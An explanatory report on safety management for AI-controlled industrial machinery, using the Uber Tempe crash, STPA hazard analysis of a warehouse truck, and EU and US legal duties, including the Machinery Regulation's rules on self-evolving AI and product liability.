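Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent video checks caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest, but did not start checking regularly. The operator in the Tempe crash had never been reprimanded, and had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

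The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Kroll and colleagues see her as an example of what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system. She broke a clear rule and could have prevented the death, but lapses of attention are so common in this kind of work that Uber should have planned for them, especially after catching 18 people.

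Uber could clearly have made some of the later changes before the crash, such as moving the radar to another frequency. The evidence that it could also have removed the braking delay is weaker. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but it had also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph. It expected a full safety management system to take four to five years, and sold the self-driving unit before then.

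### Accidents as failures of control

The general theory of accidents in Leveson's 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, fits Tempe well. Leveson treats an accident as a failure of control, in which the organisation did not keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. Traditional hazard analysis instead treats an accident as a chain of failures and looks for places to break the chain.

Control here includes maintenance, training, management and regulation as well as brakes and interlocks. Each level gives instructions to the level below and needs feedback on whether those instructions work. Uber's managers told operators not to use their phones. Cameras could have shown whether operators obeyed, but the managers rarely looked at the recordings, so they didn't get that feedback.

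An accident of this kind can happen without a broken part. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes rental cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On a ferry in Washington State, the device worked as its designers intended and disabled the cars because the ferry was moving them. When the ferry docked, the cars would not start, and tow trucks had to pull them off.

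One weakness of the theory is that almost anything can count as inadequate control after an accident. If regulators, executives, engineers and operators all failed to control the system, it can also be hard to say who should have done what. The theory is more useful before an accident, when organisations can use it to assign specific duties to specific people.

### A round of hazard analysis on the truck

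System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's method for doing this. A team can apply its four steps to the example truck as follows.

The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, in this case injuries, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the truck gets closer to a person than its stopping distance, and another is that its load falls.

The team then draws the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. The brakes are at the bottom, with the brake circuit above them, then technicians and supervisors, then the site's managers. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) puts operations management in the same diagram as the operators and automatic controllers, so the team examines managers' decisions the same way it examines a circuit's commands.

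Next, the team takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the command is missing, it comes when it should not, it comes at the wrong time, or it lasts too short or too long a time. Finally, the team looks for causes and turns the results into requirements. For the brake command, one round might produce this:

| Unsafe brake command | One possible cause | Resulting duty |
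|---|---|---|
| **Missing:** the circuit does not brake when a picker is in the truck's path | A technician has bypassed a dusty scanner to keep the truck running | The site manager forbids running a truck with a bypassed scanner and keeps a spare truck ready |
| **Given when it is dangerous:** the circuit brakes fully while the truck is carrying a pallet on raised forks | Planners have added a route on which trucks travel with their forks up | The operations manager bans travel with raised forks and has every new route checked before use |
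| **Too late:** the circuit brakes 0.4 s later than it should | A technician has set the scanner to confirm each object over ten more sweeps, to reduce false stops | The safety manager approves changes to scanner settings, and only after a new stopping test |
| **Ended too soon:** the circuit releases the brakes while a picker is still within the truck's reach | She has moved to a front corner outside the scanner's field, and the truck restarts by itself | The site manager decides where trucks may restart by themselves and provides staff to restart them everywhere else |

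The late command resembles Uber's one-second delay and has the same reason behind it. An extra 0.4 s raises the separation distance the truck needs from 3.68 m to 5.12 m, but the scanner covers only 4 m. A technician can add this delay with a few clicks in a settings menu, so the duty belongs to someone who knows what the separation distance is for.

The team must also consider commands that the circuit sends but the truck does not carry out, for example because its brakes have worn. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts keep an unsafe command on the list even if another safeguard should deal with it. This rule would have been useful at Uber, where the software's designers could leave out emergency braking because the operator was there. But the list contains no probabilities, so the company needs another way to decide which problems to fix first.

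Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They teach and promote the method, so independent comparisons carry more weight. In 2019, Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both. The main reason to use STPA on the truck is therefore that it covers managers' decisions, which an analysis of failing parts can easily leave out.

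### An owner for each safeguard

The duties that come out of such an analysis need owners. For the example truck, the company could keep a table like this one and write a person's name, and a deputy's, beside each job title:

| Safeguard | Owner | Evidence the owner reviews | Events that require fresh approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits of 2 m/s, and 1 m/s past rack ends | Site manager | Measured stopping distances and a map of near misses | New layout, heavier loads, near miss at a rack end |
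| Scanner and its field | Safety manager | Daily tests and a log of changed settings | New setting or mounting position, new layout, late detection of a person |
| Brakes | Maintenance manager | Monthly stops with a full load | New type of brake part, new floor surface, a stop longer than 1.6 m from 2 m/s |
| Camera network | Head of machine learning | Staged trials, and misses found by cameras on the racks | Model update, new lamps or work clothes, a missed person |
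| Lockout before clearing a jam | Maintenance manager | Unannounced observations on every shift | New contractor, new type of jam, anyone found working on a live truck |
| Remote supervisor | Control room manager | Drill results and waiting times for calls | More trucks per supervisor, new alarms, an alarm that nobody answered |

The person responsible for a safeguard needs the money and authority to keep it working. A maintenance manager who needs the operations manager's permission to withdraw a truck doesn't have enough authority to be responsible for its brakes. The company also needs one senior person to approve all the safeguards together, in practice by signing the safety case, because people responsible for separate safeguards can each weaken their own while relying on the others.

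### Management of change

Management of change is the procedure by which a company reviews a change before making it. The chemical industry learned its importance at Flixborough, England, where in 1974 a plant removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe. The plant had no works engineer at the time, and the only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Two months later the pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people.

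Whoever wants to change the truck describes the change, and the owners work out which safeguards it affects. They repeat the relevant tests, approve or reject the change, and tell the people who work with the truck. A temporary change needs an end date. Companies usually exempt like-for-like replacements from this process, such as a new brake pad of the same type. That exemption should not cover a retrained network, even if its maker describes the update as minor.

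The company can also limit how many people a bad update could injure by installing it on a few trucks first. Suppose an update has a flaw that would injure someone once every 10,000 truck hours. A fleet of 100 trucks, each running 5,000 hours a year, runs about 9,600 hours a week, so if the company updates every truck at once, it should expect about one injury in the first week. If it updates only five trucks, they run about 480 hours that week, and the chance of an injury is about 5%.

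This also means that a week without an injury gives the owner almost no information about the flaw, so the owner has to watch for something more frequent. If the flaw causes fifty late stops for every injury, the five trucks will probably have two or three late stops in that week, and the chance of at least one is about 91%. The trial helps only if the trucks record late stops and someone checks the records before the other 95 trucks get the update.

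### Reporting incidents

Many of the most useful reports come from people who could get into trouble for making them, such as a picker who walked where she shouldn't have or a technician who bypassed a scanner. Kroll and colleagues describe how organisations with strong safety records treat small irregularities as a warning, and investigate failures in order to improve the system, not mainly to punish individuals. An organisation with such a policy can still discipline someone who watches television at the wheel.

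Investigators also need to look beyond the person closest to the damage. Leveson and Thomas give an example from a flight simulator at the University of Graz in Austria, where pilots kept breaking the pedals. Pilots didn't break the same pedals in the real aircraft, whose nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots kept pressing harder and longer. The best solution was to change the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

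Reports are of little use if managers respond by changing how they measure the problem. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test in which risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank found that its bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that made the bank fail. A warehouse would make the same mistake if it responded to a rise in late stops by changing the definition of "late".

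### Authority to stop, and independent safety staff

Anyone in the warehouse should be able to stop a truck. Stopping the whole fleet costs much more, so people hesitate, and managers are tempted to argue about each case. After the Tempe crash, Uber let any employee request a halt to testing, but a manager can refuse a request. Kroll and colleagues point out that allowing people to raise concerns does not prevent an accident. They think the organisation has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive.

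Large internet companies offer a precedent. Their engineers and management agree on how much downtime a service may have, and if the service exceeds the limit, they delay new features. Executives can often override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because these companies accept some downtime, whereas no warehouse should accept a set number of injuries. The method can still work for near misses. A warehouse company might agree that after two late stops in a week, every truck is limited to 1 m/s until the safety manager has found the cause, and that only the managing director can overrule this, in writing.

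The safety manager must be able to make that decision without being penalised for it. Her pay should not depend on pallets moved, and she should report to someone who isn't responsible for deliveries. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in cold weather, but the launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor. Appointing an official critic may not help much. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine.

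But too much independence can also do harm. The Nimrod's safety case was weaker because the people who wrote it worked apart from the aircraft's crews and engineers. The truck's safety manager should have a separate budget and reporting line, but spend much of her time in the aisles.

### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that even a well-run organisation cannot prevent every accident in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, instead of trying to manage them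 better.

Other researchers studied organisations that seemed to be counterexamples, including US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. According to Kroll and colleagues, such organisations value maintenance, have people check each other's work, and spread responsibility for safety widely while making clear who decides. They can keep a strong safety record even when some of their equipment is unreliable.

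The evidence does not settle the dispute. Researchers chose the high-reliability organisations partly because of their good records, so the studies cannot show that these practices produced the records, or that other organisations with the same practices avoided accidents. Perrow's claim is hard to disprove, because a system that has not had an accident may still have one later. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many serious near misses, which he thought fitted Perrow's theory better.

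In 2009, Leveson and colleagues criticised both schools, arguing that their conclusions are too optimistic or too pessimistic and that research on high-reliability organisations confuses reliability with safety. The dispute continues, and a January 2026 paper listed by MIT contrasts Leveson's approach with high-reliability practices in healthcare.

The Tempe crash partly supports each side. Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other even though both worked, which is the kind of interaction Perrow described. But Uber knew about the interference before the crash and was able to remove it once it tried. An organisation with a better safety system would probably have removed it before the crash.

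A single truck in an aisle is neither very complex nor tightly coupled, since it can stop and wait. A hundred trucks that share a traffic program and receive updates on the same night are closer to the complex, tightly coupled systems Perrow described. The company can act on his diagnosis without accepting that accidents are inevitable. It can give each truck a brake circuit that works without the network, and install updates in stages. Perrow's conclusion that accidents are inevitable deserves more weight for a machine that cannot stop safely and could kill many people at once, and not building such a machine has to be an option.

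### Lessons for organisations that use AI

Several recent works apply this research to AI. Kroll and colleagues argue that AI companies repeat old mistakes when they treat benchmark results as proof of safety, reward releases above all and give safety reviewers no veto. The parallel is persuasive, but their evidence consists mainly of well-known disasters. Many companies rush their work or discourage bad news without having a disaster, so these cases cannot show how much such habits raise the risk.

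Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects that AI developers' safety frameworks concentrate on the model and neglect the people and institutions around it. Drawing on Perrow, he also argues that each safeguard added after a failure brings new complexity, which can cause new kinds of accident. The essay is conceptual and presents no new data, and its warning about complexity applies better to a warehouse with five overlapping alarm systems than to one that adds a simple brake circuit. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) is more practical and applies Leveson's method to the most advanced AI systems. It recommends starting the analysis early in development, but says that analysing systems already in use also has benefits.

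For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people in the AI industry about how they manage social and ethical risks, and asked for their reactions to STPA and failure mode and effects analysis. The interviews suggest that practitioners are open to both methods. The researchers concluded that the methods could give their risk management a useful structure, but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. The interviews were not about machinery, where engineers may already know these methods.

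Kroll and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of how American AI companies consult outsiders. The companies usually began consulting late, focused on commercially useful concerns and rarely included people who are affected by a product but do not use it. For the truck, those people are the pickers, who know which corners are blind and which trucks brake late. A company that consults only the truck's buyers and operators therefore misses some of the best information available to it.

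### What ISO 45001 and ISO/IEC 42001 leave out

Two international standards for management systems each cover part of this work. ISO 45001, from 2018, covers health and safety at work and requires an organisation to involve workers, control changes and investigate incidents. It has no specific requirements for learned software, such as which tests to repeat after retraining. It also excludes product safety, except where that affects workers and other interested parties.

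ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It includes controls for data, development, monitoring and the reporting of concerns. Because it covers chatbots as well as AI that controls trucks, it sets no stopping distance or performance level and has no lockout procedure.

Certificates for both standards cover the organisation's management system and do not establish that any particular truck is safe. A warehouse could hold both and still have hazards that neither its AI team nor its safety team checks. The AI team might test each model update for accuracy, while the safety team tests the brakes every month. If an update makes the trucks take corners faster, neither team would necessarily check whether the trucks can still stop in time. The company can prevent this by having both teams follow one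 change procedure, with one person who approves the result. An auditor could check the procedure by picking last month's model update and asking who measured the stopping distance afterwards.

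## Legal duties of makers and employers

A warehouse company can choose which manager looks after the truck's scanner, but European law determines who is legally responsible for the truck. It gives different people duties before the maker sells the truck, while an employer uses it, and after it has injured someone.

| | Before sale | During use | After an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | The truck's maker | The warehouse company, as employer | The maker, and suppliers of defective parts or software |
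| What it involves | Assessing the risks, meeting the safety requirements and documenting both | Assessing the risks on site, training staff and maintaining the truck | Paying compensation |
| Who enforces it | Market surveillance authorities | Labour inspectors | The injured person, through the courts |

*Die EU-Maschinenverordnung* (Launer and Karrasch, 2026), a lawyers' guide to the new rules, points out that companies can vary parts of civil law by contract, but safety law is mandatory. A contract between the maker and the warehouse company can settle who pays for a repair, but it cannot allow the maker to sell an unsafe truck.

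One accident can involve all three duties. If a technician shortens the scanner's field from 4 m to 2 m and the truck hits a picker, the employer has failed to keep the truck safe. The maker may have failed too, if its settings menu let anyone shorten the field without a password. A court may then have to decide whether that menu made the truck defective.

Employers' duties come mainly from two older EU directives, which each country has put into its own law. The 1989 framework directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Employers must consult workers when introducing new technology, and they remain responsible even if they hire an outside consultant. A 2009 directive requires employers to have work equipment inspected after events that could make it unsafe, such as modifications and accidents. A company that installs a new AI model on its trucks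 would be wise to treat this as a modification and repeat the stopping tests.

### The Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the maker's duties will come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation. There is no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation*, a page from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety. A maker cannot keep selling a 2025 design under the old rules after that date, because the date applies to each truck rather than each model.

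The maker has to assess the risks of its own product, including those from software updates it already plans. Launer and Karrasch list several requirements for control systems that evolve or act autonomously:

- The system must not move the machine outside its defined area.
- It must not change the limits of the safety functions.
- It must record data on safety-related decisions.
- An autonomous mobile machine needs a permanent means of supervision, such as remote control, but its safety functions must work without the operator's help.

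The last requirement suits the example truck, since no remote supervisor could react in time to a picker who steps out 2 m ahead.

For most machines, the maker can declare compliance itself. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories that need an assessment by a third party. Four are conventional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two concern learned software:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
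- machinery with embedded systems of this kind that nobody has put on the market separately

A notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a member state, carries out the assessment. The regulation requires this because, according to its preamble, these systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected, which can make harm more likely and more severe.

For embedded systems, the notified body assesses only the system, not the whole machine. This follows guidance that the notified bodies agreed among themselves, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). On the example truck, the notified body might examine a camera network that triggers the brakes when someone leans out of a rack. The maker would still have to check that the brakes act in time. The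 network that only drives the truck performs no safety function, so it falls outside both categories.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Engineers normally train a neural network and freeze it before installing it, so it doesn't change in use. If "self-evolving" covers only systems that keep learning after installation, a neural network embedded in a camera doesn't need assessment by a notified body. If the term covers any behaviour that came from training, the network does need that assessment.

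Launer and Karrasch take the narrow view that the two categories exclude a fully trained system that no longer develops. Metalltechnische Industrie's *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung* (2026), slides from an Austrian industry association, takes the same view and cites recital 55, which excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The wording of Annex III, which IBF Solutions quotes, also favours this view. It requires makers to consider hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour, which seems to describe a system that changes after sale.

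Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) defends the broad view. It argues that the unpredictability comes from how a network acquired its behaviour, so freezing the network doesn't remove it. Intertek is a testing company that sells AI assessments and would gain from this reading. But the preamble's reasons support the broad view, because a frozen network is just as opaque and dependent on its data. Recital 55 is also less decisive than it looks, because a frozen network arguably meets only half of its description. The network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it to recognise people the way a programmer writes a rule.

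Oddly, the narrow view would also leave the two categories almost empty if makers follow TR 5469. Under that report's classification, training must be finished before any AI is used in a safety function.

The narrow view is closer to the meaning of "self-evolving", although the broad view better fits the rule's purpose. A maker that can't wait for an answer should weigh the time and money an unnecessary assessment would take against the risk that the authorities will stop sales if a required one is missing.

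The dispute matters less for a camera sold separately as a safety device. The regulation's second list of products includes devices that detect people, whatever technology they use. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from April, makers can certify products on this list themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards, and once they are officially listed, products that follow them are presumed to comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French body for occupational risks, reports that no such standards for AI exist yet under the regulation. A separately sold AI camera that detects people therefore probably needs assessment by a notified body, whichever side of the dispute is right.

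Official guidance on the phrase is not ready. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of an official guide on 5 November 2026, but not the draft on AI safety functions, because the guide's editors had not fully agreed on it. The finished guide won't be binding. The Commission told the group in 2025 that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice, according to the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

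In the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), four trade associations for machine makers asked for the third-party rules for AI to start at least 24 months after the guide clarifies them. The amendment lawmakers adopted in July 2026 did not include this delay, so makers may have to comply in January without knowing which products the rules cover.

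### A customer who retrains the model

If the warehouse company retrains the truck's model on its own recordings, it may legally become the truck's maker. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification if the original maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and the machine then needs significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment and takes on the maker's duties for what has changed.

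| What the company does | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Retrains the driving model to find shelves faster, with the same speeds, routes and scanner | No substantial modification, but the company must still keep the truck safe as an employer |
| Retrains it to corner faster with raised forks, so that the truck needs a new circuit to stop it tipping over | Substantial modification, and the company takes on the maker's duties |
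| Uses the maker's own retraining tool, within limits that the maker has assessed | The maker planned for the change and remains responsible for its assessment |
| Retrains the camera network that stops the truck for people | Depends on whether the network now misses more people and the truck needs further protection |

The rule is weak in the last case because the company can't tell from the retraining itself whether the risk has increased. It has to repeat the staged trials to find out, and a company that skips them may sincerely believe it has modified nothing important. The maker can help by locking the safety-related network and stating in the manual which changes its assessment covers.

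### Machinery leaves the AI Act's high-risk regime

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including rules on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness. These were due to apply to AI safety components in machinery from August 2027, alongside the Machinery Regulation. But Regulation 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly, mainly those on classification and real-world testing.

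The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It will do this through delegated acts, which the Parliament or the Council can block. Until there are harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation, makers may use those written for the AI Act.

Lawmakers made the change because the two laws might overlap. The maker of an anti-collision camera, for example, could have had to satisfy both for the same component. The German machinery association VDMA favoured the change, but warned during the negotiations that a "halfway solution" might create even more confusion. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, describes the change as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

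Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers' safeguards unsettled, possibly until August 2028, and that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer them. They give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record that could explain why.

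Their objection about timing is only partly right. The same regulation also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products, such as toys and lifts, to August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, the rules for machinery will start by then too. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require records of safety-related decisions for new machines. But if the Commission is late, the rules for toys will still start in August 2028, without those for machinery.

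The unions' concern about content is stronger. The Commission must carry over the requirements for the AI system itself and the maker's duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list leaves out Article 26 of the AI Act, which covers organisations that use high-risk AI and would have required employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. The 1989 directive fills part of this gap by requiring employers to consult workers on new technology.

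Ståhl and Romani are right that standards cannot replace the law. A maker that follows an AI Act standard is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, but the Commission still has to write those requirements.

The dispute over frozen models also affects the 2028 rules. A safety component counts as high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" may therefore determine both whether a notified body examines a network that a maker builds into its own truck and whether the new AI requirements apply to that network.

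In the meantime, the rules depend on when the maker puts each truck on the market:

| Truck goes on the market | Safety rules for the maker |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on autonomous control and third-party assessment |
| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The same, plus the new requirements for high-risk AI |

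The employer's duties apply throughout. The gap may affect few machines so far. In April 2025, a representative of the European standards bodies told the Commission's expert group that not many machines seemed to use AI for safety. That could change well before August 2028.

### Compensation after an injury

The EU's new product liability directive covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one treats software and AI systems as products, whether sold separately or inside a machine, but exempts free, open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

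To hold the truck's maker liable, an injured picker has to prove that the truck was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If the defect lies in a model that another company supplied, she can also claim against that company. The maker is liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to provide updates needed for safety, as long as the software remains under its control.

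A person injured by an AI-controlled truck would find it very hard to prove a defect in its learned system without the maker's records. If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the truck's logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the truck was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the injured person shows that the truck did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect is likely.

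A customer that substantially modifies the truck outside the original maker's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. It can avoid liability by showing that the defect comes from a part the modification did not affect. To avoid liability, the original maker has to show that the defect probably did not exist when it put the truck on the market.

Makers can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law has removed this defence. A maker might try this defence after its network fails to detect a picker in a reflective jacket. It should fail, because the test is whether the defect could have been discovered using the most advanced knowledge at the time, and a staged trial with such a jacket would have revealed it.

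The new rules need national laws to put them into effect, and Germany's was still before parliament when Launer and Karrasch wrote in May 2026. They add that courts often use technical standards to judge negligence, so a maker that ignores a voluntary standard takes a legal risk.

### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA regulates employers, not machine makers, and no federal agency approves industrial robots before sale. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules, such as those on lockout and machine guarding, and the "general duty clause" of a 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

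To cite an employer under this clause, OSHA must show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Voluntary standards can help to prove both. The main American robot standard, R15.06, has a 2025 edition based on the revised ISO 10218, and B56.5 covers driverless industrial trucks. An inspector can compare a truck scanner that covers only 2 m ahead with established practice, but has much less established practice to cite when a camera network fails to detect reflective jackets.

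OSHA's fines are small for a large company. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. Makers face a greater risk from product liability suits under state law. Workers' compensation usually prevents injured employees from suing their employer, so they sue the maker, as Robert Williams's estate sued Litton after the 1979 accident at Ford. American courts have not settled when software alone counts as a product. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products.

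Three lawsuits that made news in 2025 show what reaches the courts:

- In August, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver assistance killed a woman standing beside the road. The driver had been reaching for his phone. The jury's award against Tesla came to about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.
- In a case reported in September, the technician Peter Hinterdobler claimed $51 million from Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc. He says a robot arm struck him in 2023 while he was helping to take it apart at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California.
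- In November, Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company. He alleges that it dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and denies his allegations.

The Miami case concerned a car, the Fremont case involves a conventional robot and the Figure case is about a dismissal, so none of them settles when a learned controller in a workplace machine is defective. Under the Machinery Regulation, authorities can see a maker's technical documentation on its robot's safety before anyone is hurt, because the maker has to keep it and provide it on request. In the United States, by contrast, Gruendel's warnings in the Figure case became public because he sued.
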